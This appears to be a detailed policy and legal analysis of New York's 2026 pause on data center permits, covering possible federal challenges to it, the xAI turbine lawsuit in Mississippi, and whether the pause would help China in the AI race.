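Congress could override New York's pause, but Trump probably can't do it alone. His demand had no legal force, and his existing powers are poorly suited to stopping the pause. As of early December 2026, no federal agency appears to have sued New York or cut its funding over the pause, and no developer appears to have challenged Executive Order 62 in court. On 10 November, Overcash was still urging the administration to act.

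The best test of the administration's legal arguments so far is in Mississippi, where the Justice Department tried to end a pollution lawsuit over the power plant for one of Elon Musk's data centers.

### Why Trump's demand doesn't bind Hochul

Trump can direct federal agencies, within the law, but not Governor Hochul, who answers to New York's constitution, courts and voters.

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal laws and treaties are "the supreme Law of the Land" and override conflicting state law. A president can't override a state law just by opposing it. An executive order can sometimes do so, but only when it rests on a power that Congress or the Constitution gave the president.

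Even Congress can't order state officials to carry out a federal program. New York won the leading case in 1992, when the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress wanted or take ownership of it. In 1997 the Court extended the rule to local police, whom Congress had told to run background checks on gun buyers. So Washington can't order DEC's staff to grant a permit, but Congress can remove the need for one, which is one form of preemption.

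### Preemption and a DEC permit

Suppose a 60 MW data center needs two permits from DEC, one for its diesel generators' exhaust and one to take water from a river. A court deciding whether federal law displaces New York's power to withhold them would start by presuming that it doesn't, because states have traditionally controlled land use and protected public health.

Express preemption occurs when Congress passes a law that explicitly bars states from regulating something. The Clean Air Act does this for new cars, with an exception for California. But it generally lets states set stricter rules than Washington's for generators, factories and other fixed sources of pollution. No federal law prohibits states from refusing or delaying permits for data centers, so express preemption wouldn't help the developer with either permit.

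Field preemption occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room. Nuclear safety is the usual example. Yet in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, because the state was worried about the cost of plants that had no permanent way to dispose of their waste. The Court accepted that Congress wanted more nuclear power, but not that Congress wanted it regardless of the consequences. The case is a very strong precedent for New York, because California had stopped approving a whole class of facilities that federal policy favored. California also won even though the federal government licenses every reactor, while data centers need no federal license.

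Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A developer can obey both by waiting, so an opponent of the pause would have to argue obstruction, which requires a goal that Congress has put into law. Trump's orders call for AI dominance, but Congress hasn't passed a law on where data centers should go. Foley & Lardner describe states as stepping in "in the absence of a federal framework".

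The pause on air permits is more open to federal challenge than the pause on water permits. DEC issues many air permits under a plan that the EPA has approved, and the Clean Air Act gives states one year to decide on a complete application from certain major sources of pollution. If DEC held a complete application for longer, it could break federal law. Hochul's order mostly avoids this problem because it covers only applications that DEC hasn't found complete. A developer could still accuse DEC of calling a finished application incomplete to delay the start of the one-year period. But many data centers limit how long their generators run, which can keep them out of the "major" category, where the deadline applies.

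The EPA could also decide that New York was failing to run the federal operating permit program and eventually take it over. But the act first gives a state at least 18 months to fix its mistakes, which is longer than Hochul says the pause will last. Even then, the EPA couldn't issue the water permit, because New York requires it under its own law.

### A new act of Congress

Congress has overridden local resistance to infrastructure before. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left decisions about cell phone towers with local governments but set limits on those decisions. Local governments can't effectively prohibit wireless service, discriminate unreasonably between competing companies, or reject a tower over the health effects of radio waves if its emissions meet federal limits. They must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons, supported by evidence, if they refuse. A company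 that is turned down has 30 days to sue.

The Federal Communications Commission later set deadlines for these decisions. In 2018 it ruled that the act bars moratoriums on building telecommunications networks, and a federal appeals court upheld that ruling in 2020.

A similar law for data centers could give states six months to decide on a permit and let developers sue if they missed the deadline. That would end New York's pause without making DEC approve anything. Congress almost certainly has the power to pass such a law, because data centers sell their services across state lines. Writing the law as a right for developers would be safer than writing it as a command to DEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting, because it regulated the states rather than the people placing or taking bets.

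The analogy with cell towers is imperfect because residents of a town that refuses a tower may lose their signal, whereas a data center in Ohio can serve many customers in New York. This difference weakens the case for a federal override, though it probably wouldn't make one illegal.

The larger problem is finding the votes, which makes an act of Congress one of the hardest routes politically, even though it is the strongest legally. Reason noted that large majorities oppose data centers in their own communities and that more people would rather live beside a steel mill than a data center. Bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and most of the data center bills Congress considered in 2026 were about electricity costs and water.

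### Building on federal land

The federal government could avoid some state and local rules by putting data centers on its own land. The White House's July 2025 permitting order directs agencies to look for sites. In 2025 the Energy Department listed Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island among 16 possible locations, but the first four it chose were in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee.

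Local zoning generally can't stop the federal government's own projects, but a private developer on federal land has less protection from state rules. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that California could require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest. But it suggested that a state couldn't use such a permit to dictate how federal land is used, and a blanket pause comes closer to doing that than an environmental permit does. New York would have a stronger case for enforcing ordinary pollution limits on federal land than for refusing to process any application.

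Congress has also required federal facilities to follow state air pollution rules, including permit requirements. The president can exempt a federal pollution source for up to a year at a time if he finds it in the "paramount interest of the United States". The exemption covers sources belonging to the executive branch, so a commercial data center renting land on an Army base probably wouldn't qualify.

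Building on federal land wouldn't solve the electricity problem either, because the data center would still need a connection to New York's grid or its own power plant. It also wouldn't help the projects already on hold, such as Stream's at STAMP, whose developers have chosen private land.

### Emergency and defense powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill the government's orders first. It also lets him use loans and purchases to expand production of things the military needs. Trump could use the act to put a data center's order for transformers ahead of other orders, but it doesn't give him a general power to waive state environmental permits.

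One clause protects companies from damages and penalties for obeying an order under the act. A developer might cite it if Trump ordered construction to start without a DEC permit. But the clause is usually used to excuse a supplier that delays one customer to serve the government, so this would be a stretch, and few lenders would put billions of dollars into a building on that theory.

Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025. An emergency declaration lets a president use powers that Congress has written into other laws, but none of them clearly covers a data center's permits. The closest may be a section of the Federal Power Act that lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run in an emergency, even if running it breaks state environmental rules. The administration has used this power to keep old plants open. An order that conflicts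 with environmental rules lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed. That arrangement suits an existing plant much better than an unbuilt data center.

The president's constitutional powers alone probably wouldn't let him override the pause. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, even though the army needed the steel. A president would have a harder time justifying such action for an unbuilt data center in Genesee County.

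### Conditions on federal money

Washington can attach conditions to the money it offers states, and states can refuse the money. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's Medicaid funding for refusing to expand the program.

Conditions on federal grants to a state must be clear when the state accepts the money, and they must relate to the money's purpose. Congress sets them or authorizes an agency to do so. These limits make Trump's December 2025 order a weak tool against the pause. The order mainly targets broadband grants, and subsidies for rural internet have little to do with permits for diesel generators at a data center.

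New York has already fought the administration over a similar threat. In 2025 the Transportation Department threatened to withhold approvals and money because of New York City's congestion toll, and that May a federal judge blocked it from doing so while the case continued.

Still, a funding threat is the fastest of these options, because an agency can stop a payment long before a court rules on whether that was legal. If Trump wanted to pressure Hochul without waiting for Congress, he would probably start with one.

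### A lawsuit under the Commerce Clause

The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts also read it as a limit on the states when Congress has not legislated. A state law that favors local businesses over outsiders is usually invalid, but Hochul's order applies equally to a developer from Texas and one from Buffalo.

When a state law treats everyone alike, a challenger has to show that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Challengers rarely win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to California's ban on meat from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. New York's pause isn't designed to control what happens in other states, and its stated aims, such as protecting water supplies and household bills, are ordinary reasons for a state to act.

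A challenger could cite the exemption for Empire AI, the state-backed research consortium, to argue that New York was protecting its own project from competitors. But the exemption also covers other research, and courts give states more freedom to favor public bodies than to favor local companies.

The attorney general's AI Litigation Task Force could challenge the pause in court. The Justice Department sued New York in May 2025 over a law that charges fossil fuel companies for climate damage, weeks after Trump ordered a campaign against state climate policies. Legal experts told Newsday that the administration would have to challenge such laws in court to stop their enforcement, and the same is true of the pause.

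### The xAI turbines in Mississippi

The administration has already cited national security in court to defend a data center's power supply. The data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and gets power from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, says xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines there without permits between August and December 2025. By April 2026 there were at least 27, with at least 495 MW of capacity, according to the complaint described in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The NAACP says they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year.

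Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that it didn't need permits for the turbines. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters in citizen suits. The NAACP and its Mississippi branch gave notice on 13 February, sued xAI on 14 April and asked for an emergency order on 6 May, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). They want the court to stop the turbines until xAI gets permits and installs pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which would go to the US Treasury.

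On 15 June the federal government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The act allows the government to join a citizen suit "as a matter of right". The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that this must include a right to dismiss the suit, because Article II of the Constitution makes enforcing federal law the executive branch's job. By that reasoning, a private group shouldn't be able to punish a polluter if the government chooses not to.

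In a declaration accompanying the motion, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He listed Grok as one of three models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. He wrote that it had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the military campaign Operation Epic Fury. He warned that limits on xAI's energy or computing power could hurt many military tools.

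Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, called the motion a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies", according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026). Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, found it "particularly audacious" because the government was claiming a constitutional power.

The government's theory would reach well beyond xAI because nearly every major federal environmental law has similar citizen-suit rules, as Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out. The False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government, expressly allows the Justice Department to dismiss their cases. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* explains that a win for the government would mean reading the same power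 into a law that doesn't mention it.

The NAACP responded to the Justice Department's motion by arguing that the act gives only the EPA administrator a right to join the case, according to E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*. In July the department added that the administrator, Lee Zeldin, supported its motion.

Judge Debra Brown said at a conference in August that she intended to refuse the dismissal. On 18 September, before she ruled, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, which declined to pause the case. Brown ruled on 19 October that the EPA administrator could join the suit but couldn't end it. She found that Congress allowed officials to use enforcement to block a citizen suit only if they brought and diligently pursued their own case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution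 case against xAI*). The EPA hadn't brought one. She also held that the national security argument was irrelevant to the motion.

The government tried again on 23 October with a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that the case can't go on if the United States objects. On 30 October, she refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She ruled that the turbines weren't exempt as "mobile sources" and that citizen suits are constitutional, Stan reported. Neither decision settles whether xAI broke the law, and no later ruling appears to have changed either by early December.

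Brown didn't reject Stanley's evidence about Grok. The Justice Department had told her that the government's reasons shouldn't affect her decision, because it claimed a right to dismiss the case for any reason. Brown found no such power in the law, and the national security concern didn't create one. We can infer little from the case about how a court would weigh that concern if a law made it relevant. The government could also win on appeal, since several Fifth Circuit judges expressed related worries about citizen suits in a 2024 dissent, according to Beveridge & Diamond.

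New York's situation differs in ways that mostly favor the state:

| | xAI's turbines | New York's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands in the project's way | Private groups | The state |
| State regulator's position | No permits needed | Permits needed, but on hold |
| Main law in dispute | Federal Clean Air Act | State permit law and the governor's order |
| Facility | Already running, with a military user | Mostly not built |
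| What Washington would need | Power to end a private lawsuit | Power to override a state |

New York could use the Justice Department's arguments in Mississippi against it. The department stressed that Mississippi was responsible for any permits and had decided that xAI needed none. It also attached a letter in which the state warned that the lawsuit would disrupt the act's balance of "cooperative Federalism". New York can argue that Washington should also respect its decision to pause permits.

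A win for the government on appeal wouldn't lift New York's pause either. It might stop groups like Earthjustice from suing a data center under federal law. But if a developer built without a DEC permit, New York could still enforce state law in state court, even if the Justice Department objected.

The October ruling on mobile sources may matter more to developers, some of whom may hope to avoid needing a paused air permit by bringing in turbines on trailers. The ruling came from a Mississippi court and doesn't bind New York's courts, but it makes that plan look riskier.

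### Developers' lawsuits

Developers have had some success against local bans. Hill County, the first county in Texas to pass a one-year ban, repealed it a week after a developer sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. The developer argued that the county had no authority to pass the ban. In Hawkins, Tennessee, a cryptocurrency mining company sued over a data center ban, claiming the ban violated its rights to due process and equal protection.

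The Hill County argument would be harder to use against New York. A county has only the powers its state gives it, and Texas gives its counties few over land use. A state doesn't need anyone's permission to regulate pollution and water. A developer could still argue that the wrong branch of New York's government made the decision.

The constitutional claims would also be hard to win. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically amount to taking the owners' property, which would have required compensation. Hochul's pause is supposed to last about a third as long. A developer could also bring an equal protection claim if a rival's identical project escaped the pause because DEC declared the rival's application complete a day earlier, but courts usually accept a cutoff date if there is a rational reason for it.

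New York protects developers who have "vested rights", which generally means that they got a valid permit and then did substantial work relying on it. The order doesn't affect permits already issued, so the best plaintiff would be a company, if one exists, with a half-built data center that still needs one more permit.

Private companies may sue each other first. Kosek and Lee advised owners and contractors to check their contract terms on delays, damages and events outside their control before the pause causes a dispute.

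### Did Hochul have the authority?

The more serious legal risk to the pause comes from New York law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists several unsettled questions, including whether a governor can suspend permit processing by executive order and whether the order amounts to a new regulation that skipped the formal rulemaking process.

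Hochul appoints the head of DEC and can direct its work, but she and the department must follow laws the Legislature has passed. In 1978 New York's highest court struck down an order by Governor Hugh Carey that made many state employees disclose their finances and limited their political activities. The court decided that Carey had made policy that was the Legislature's to make.

A developer would probably rely on New York's permit law, which sets deadlines for DEC. The department normally has 15 days, or 60 for some federal programs, to say whether an application is complete. If it doesn't respond, the application counts as complete. If DEC then misses the deadline for a decision, the applicant can send a certified letter, and the permit is generally granted automatically after five more working days without an answer. A governor can suspend such laws during a declared disaster, but the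 law firms that summarized the order in July mentioned no declaration.

The state's best reply is that environmental review comes first. Under New York's rules, an application usually isn't complete until officials either decide that the project won't do significant harm or accept a draft impact statement. Cuddy & Feder connects the pause to this review law. DEC could argue that it can't judge a hyperscale project properly until the statewide study is done. That argument is weaker for a project that has finished its own review, since a generic study doesn't normally stop every individual application.

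The closest recent parallel is Hochul's decision in June 2024 to pause New York City's congestion toll weeks before it was due to start. Opponents sued under Article 78, the state procedure for challenging officials' decisions, and one group called the pause "arbitrary and capricious". Opponents also argued that Hochul had no choice because under the law the transit authority "shall" run the toll, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Can Hochul Be Sued Into Overturning Her Unlawful Congestion Pricing Pause* (2024). A judge let the challenge proceed, but Hochul revived the toll that November, so the courts never fully settled how far her power went. Developers have a similar argument about DEC's deadlines, but the permit law still lets DEC refuse a project.

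They could also borrow arguments from New York's lawsuit against Trump's pause on wind farm permits. New York and its allies argued that federal agencies must decide on applications within a "reasonable time". A clean energy trade group that joined them said an indefinite pause amounted to a new rule, which required public notice and comment. The court allowed those claims to proceed, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Recognizes New York's Interest in Challenging Legality*. Federal procedure doesn't govern DEC, but New York has its own rulemaking law. Hochul can answer that her pause has a stated purpose and ends when a study is finished, though the study has no fixed deadline.

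The Legislature's bill shows that lawmakers wanted a pause, but it also lets a developer argue that Hochul imposed her own version without signing theirs. If she signed the bill, the state would have clear authority for the pause it creates. Hodgson Russ thought in July that Hochul would probably veto it by the end of the year, despite her reported assurance to the Assembly speaker.

A developer that won in court might not gain much. A judge would probably order DEC to process the application, which DEC could still deny. Most Article 78 cases must also be filed within four months, so the deadline to challenge the July order directly may have passed in mid-November. A company whose application DEC put on hold later could argue that its four months started on the date of the hold. But a lawsuit could easily outlast the pause, and the company would be suing the department whose approval it needs.

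## Would the pause help China in AI?

A one-year pause in New York alone would help China very little. It would probably set back the growth of US data centers by days or weeks, and China's AI companies are mainly short of chips, which New York's permits don't affect. The argument that a pause would help China is much stronger if several large states stop construction for years.

Trump warned in his post that the country could lose AI to China, and the investor Bill Ackman repeated the point. They reason that AI progress needs computing power, which needs data centers. In their view, a state pause would cancel or delay data centers, leaving American companies with less computing power and letting China catch up.

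Bennett (2026) reported in *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground* that Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the pause "backwards" and that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, warned that "China wins". The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026) described the pause as a setback for the whole country.

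Trump also claimed that Alabama, Texas and other states would get the data centers that New York turned away. If so, moving the projects would delay them but would not reduce US computing power. AlleyWatch's *New York Just Declared War on the Future* (2026), which also attacked the pause, argued that every gigawatt New York refuses "gets built in Virginia, Texas, Georgia — or overseas". Only the projects that went overseas would reduce US capacity, and an American company that left New York could choose Canada or Malaysia over China.

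### Does AI progress depend on more data centers?

It would, but less directly than Trump assumes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

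One large data center can do that much computing fairly quickly. Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, would take roughly three to five weeks if all its chips worked on a single training run at 40% of their rated speed. So a lab that loses one possible site in Genesee County can still train its next model elsewhere.

Computing power still matters a great deal. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since labs find better algorithms partly by running many experiments. Labs also need chips to serve their users. But most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to customers other than the top labs, according to the research group Epoch AI, so a lab that needs more can often outbid other customers. That will get harder if the top labs' share keeps growing. Within a few years, their progress could depend much more on how fast the whole industry adds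 computing power.

Better algorithms also make America's lead in data centers less secure. If Chinese labs learned the same methods, they could train comparable models on the chips they already have. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a user of the forum LessWrong, concludes from Kaplan's figures that international agreements may fail if they monitor only the largest clusters of chips, because smaller clusters may be enough to build dangerous systems.

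### Computing power and electricity in the two countries

The United States has far more AI computing power than China, but China is adding far more electricity.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% of world total | About 10% |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Over 70%, held by five companies | Just over 5% |
| New generating capacity in 2024, by official counts | About 50 GW | About 430 GW |

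The location figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and include chips that China makes itself. The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

China's total computing power is uncertain because some of its chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Even at the high estimate, China would still have far less computing power than the United States.

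China's share of the world's AI capacity looks larger when measured in gigawatts of electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11% and assumes it will reach 15% by 2031. Chinese chips do less computing per watt, so a gigawatt of data centers in China provides less computing power than a gigawatt in the United States.

The first building at Horinger, in China, and the first Lake Mariner building that serves Anthropic, in New York, each have 42 MW of power for computers, not counting cooling. The Chinese building holds about 19,000 H100-equivalents and went into operation 20 months after crews began clearing the land, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The New York building holds about 59,000 and took 11 months, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*. This comparison is evidence against the idea that China always builds faster, but two buildings can't settle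 which country builds faster in general, and Lake Mariner had the advantage of being a former coal plant.

The strongest argument for worrying about China is its electricity supply. China has 61 nuclear reactors and is building 39 more, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before*. The article compares data center moratoriums to America's long failure to build reactors and warns that a temporary stop can become permanent. Much of China's new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night, so the gap in electricity generated is smaller than the gap in the table, but it is still very large. If China solves its chip problem in the 2030s, it could probably power new data centers much more easily than the United States.

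New York's pause does little to change that. The state is short of power plants and power lines, and withholding a data center's air permit doesn't reduce the electricity available to other states.

### How much of the national build-out is in New York?

New York is a minor location for data centers and an even smaller one for AI. Using a commercial directory, the Pew Research Center counted 148 operating data centers there in February 2026, less than 8% of the national total. Virginia had 398 and Texas had 296. New York's share of capacity is probably much lower, because only four of its data centers were hyperscale in July. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) lists the world's eight largest hyperscale markets. Five are in the United States, and New York isn't one of them.

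Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, nearly all of them American, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. The two New York sites it lists, both at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus on Lake Ontario, had about 100 MW running in August, or 0.6% of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner*, more than half of that 100 MW serves Core42, a subsidiary of an Emirati company.

Epoch AI estimates that its site data cover only about 46% of global AI computing power, and it looks mainly for sites that will reach 100 MW. But a large AI campus in New York would be hard to miss in satellite images, so the state's true share is unlikely to be many times the recorded share.

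Lake Mariner should reach about 436 MW in early 2027. The campus would then hold nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents, almost six times what Epoch AI expects at Horinger by the end of 2026. TeraWulf says the order won't disrupt this work, so New York's frontier AI capacity could more than quadruple during the pause.

Even then, Lake Mariner would be small by national standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Microsoft's Wisconsin site as the largest planned, at about 2,263 MW. The next four are in Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee, so none of the five needs a permit from New York. Together they are due to reach about 9.1 GW by 2028.

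### Comparing 12 GW with 134 GW

New York's share of the country's proposed data center capacity is far below the roughly 9% that a simple division gives. That calculation divides the nearly 12 GW of requests for grid connections cited in New York's order by the 134 GW of proposed data centers that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie has tracked across the country.

The national figure dates from mid-2025, when *U.S. utilities caught “flat-footed” by surging data center electricity, Wood Mackenzie says* (Jaffe, 2025) reported it. A July 2026 article by Jaffe repeated it as if it were current. Both articles call it a 68% increase on the previous year's 50 GW, but the increase is 168%. By the first quarter of 2026, Wood Mackenzie was tracking 331 GW, according to the American Public Power Association. New York's queue also doubled after July 2025, so comparing its 2026 total with a 2025 national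 total exaggerates the state's share.

The two figures also measure different things. Wood Mackenzie's covers data center projects that developers have disclosed, while New York's covers a queue of requests for electricity, which also includes factories and may include duplicates. A project that hasn't requested power yet may be included in Wood Mackenzie's figure but not be in any queue.

A fairer comparison is between New York's requests and national requests. US data center developers have asked for 1,066 GW, according to Techstrong IT, and the nearly 12 GW requested in New York is about 1.1% of that. Wood Mackenzie expects utilities and grid operators to supply only 28% of the national total. NYISO, the state's grid operator, has similar doubts about its own queue.

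New York's share of planned projects is somewhat higher. Cleanview's 9.8 GW of planned data centers in the state is about 3% of Wood Mackenzie's total of 331 GW. The two companies may use different definitions, but their totals for Texas are close, at nearly 100 GW each. New York also wasn't among the nine states Jaffe listed in 2025 with at least 5 GW of proposals, which suggests a share below 4%.

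So New York probably has between 1% and 3% of the data centers that developers want to build in the United States.

### One state for a year, or many states for longer

The effect of a pause depends partly on how many states adopt one. The consultancy S&P Global (2025) forecasts that US data centers will need 75.8 GW in 2026 and 108 GW in 2028, an increase of about 16 GW a year.

NYISO's ten-year assessment assumes 1.7 GW of new data centers in New York, or about 0.17 GW a year. If developers built the 2 GW that DC Byte counts as committed or early-stage over four years, they would add 0.5 GW a year. In an extreme case, they would build all 9.8 GW of the projects Cleanview tracks within five years, adding about 2 GW a year.

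The wider scenarios are hypothetical. In one, states with a quarter of the country's growth pause for two years, and in the other, states with half of it pause for three. The last column assumes that half of the delayed capacity moves to other states without losing any time.

| Who pauses | Capacity delayed | National setback | Setback if half moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York for a year, NYISO's assumption | 0.17 GW | 4 days | 2 days |
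| New York for a year, DC Byte's projects | 0.5 GW | 11 days | 6 days |
| New York for a year, all planned projects | 2 GW | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| States with a quarter of growth, two years | 8 GW | 6 months | 3 months |
| States with half of growth, three years | 24 GW | 18 months | 9 months |

The "national setback" is how long the whole country would take to add the delayed capacity at 16 GW a year. The estimate could be too low for New York if the study takes longer than planned, or if developers lose their place in line for equipment and can't restart quickly, and too high if projects would have waited for a grid connection anyway. The calculation also treats all data centers alike, although AI companies could take over space that other customers would have used.

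The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity worldwide is growing about 2.5 times a year. If China grew that fast and the United States added nothing, China would need a little over two years to catch up, which makes a delay of four or even 11 days trivial.

A larger setback, such as losing nine months of construction, could matter a lot if the best American models are less than a year ahead of China's, because a lead in computing power doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models. Pauses in many states would also leave developers fewer places to build. Texas alone has about 30% of the national data center pipeline, so a long pause there would do roughly ten times as much damage as one in New York.

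This is why the pause's opponents worry more about the precedent than about New York's own projects. Lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by mid-July, Long and Webb reported. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute told Combs that more states might close their borders to infrastructure that is "crucial to our economic and national security". That fear is reasonable, but it depends on what other states do, which Hochul can influence by example but can't control.

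Construction plans were also slowing before New York's pause. Developers added more than 60 GW to the project pipeline Wood Mackenzie tracks in the third quarter of 2025 but only 36 GW in the first quarter of 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Wood Mackenzie attributed this partly to a tougher regulatory environment and said established developers were concentrating on projects they had already announced. The Washington Examiner reported that half of the data centers planned for 2026 had been delayed or canceled. If that is right, New York's pause adds only a little to a much larger slowdown.

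### Chips, memory and power equipment

AI data centers need good chips, and China can't get enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and US export controls limit China's supply. Epoch AI expects the gap in usable memory between Nvidia and Huawei to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. China would still be far behind, and more data centers wouldn't solve the problem. Operators reportedly fill only about three-quarters of their racks at Horinger.

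Almost all of the world's AI computing power depends on a single chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026). A war or blockade there would hurt the United States far more than any state's permit rules. Epoch AI estimates, however, that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supplies.

Trump's own decisions about chip exports matter much more to China than Hochul's order does. In December 2025, he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more advanced chip than the ones it could sell there before. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. An H200 does about as much computing as an H100. Housing that much computing power at the density of Anthropic's buildings at Lake Mariner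 would take about 2.1 GW, slightly more than all the New York capacity DC Byte counts as committed or early-stage.

These shortages also limit how much a pause can set back the United States. If chips, transformers or gas turbines are the main shortage, a company that can't install them in New York can install them in Ohio, and the national total hardly changes. Wood Mackenzie's *With the US data center pipeline surging, regulated utilities are proving advantaged* lists bottlenecks in critical equipment alongside slow grid connections and permits. US spending on power-generation equipment for data centers could rise from $2.6 billion in 2025 to $65 billion in 2030, according to Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion*.

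A pause sets the United States back more when sites with power are scarcer than chips and equipment. That may already be true in some places, since developers are asking for far more electricity than utilities can supply. But New York has so little spare power that few of its paused projects could have eased the shortage quickly.

### Public consent and the risks of racing

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead also think developers need to offer communities more. About seven in ten Americans oppose data centers near their homes, according to a Gallup poll that Combs cites. Caleb Max, who runs the National Artificial Intelligence Association, told Long and Webb that "it's going to get a lot worse" if the industry doesn't start solving the problem soon. On this view, strict rules on bills, water and noise could speed up construction in the long run because fewer towns would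 fight it.

Brookings supports safeguards but not moratoriums. It argues that slowing construction won't stop the demand for computing power, and recommends more transparency and agreements that benefit host communities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, wants democracies to clear permit backlogs and grid queues. But it says they need to keep their lead over authoritarian countries and don't need to speed up AI construction overall. New York's pause adds to the permit backlog for now. The final rules could make residents more willing to accept data centers, but nobody can test that until the state has written them.

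Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the speed of AI development is itself dangerous. He told Long and Webb that "maybe we better slow the process up" to understand AI's effects on the economy, privacy and children's mental health, and "existential threats as well". He and others who fear those threats see a race with China as a reason for caution, because companies in a race have less time to make their systems safe. Critics usually object that China wouldn't slow down just because the United States did. America's sevenfold lead in computing power gives it some room to slow down anyway, but less if Chinese labs can do more with fewer chips.

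A delay of days in New York is too short to help China much or to make AI development much safer. Kaplan also worries about AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, but the proposals he discusses would limit AI models, not buildings. His counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. New York's pause ends when DPS finishes its study, regardless of progress on AI safety.

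## What happened after Trump's demand?

New York kept the pause. Hochul campaigned on it, won re-election by about 20 points on 3 November 2026, and by 4 December seemed ready to sign the Legislature's stricter bill as well. Governors of both parties restricted data centers in other states. Trump kept promoting data centers, while many Republican candidates backed away from them.

### The polls and the election

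New York voters supported the pause by 2 to 1 in a Siena University poll in August, Campbell reported. In September, Siena found that 63% wouldn't want a data center near their area even after the pause ends. Hochul says she wants companies to come back under better rules, but many voters seem to object to living near a data center at all, and requiring data centers to pay for their own electricity may not change their minds.

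In an October Quinnipiac University poll, only 2% of likely voters said AI data centers mattered most in their choice for governor, while 22% named the economy and 19% the cost of living. The 2% may understate the issue's importance, because someone angry about an electricity bill could have answered "cost of living". Still, many voters seem to support the pause without feeling strongly about it.

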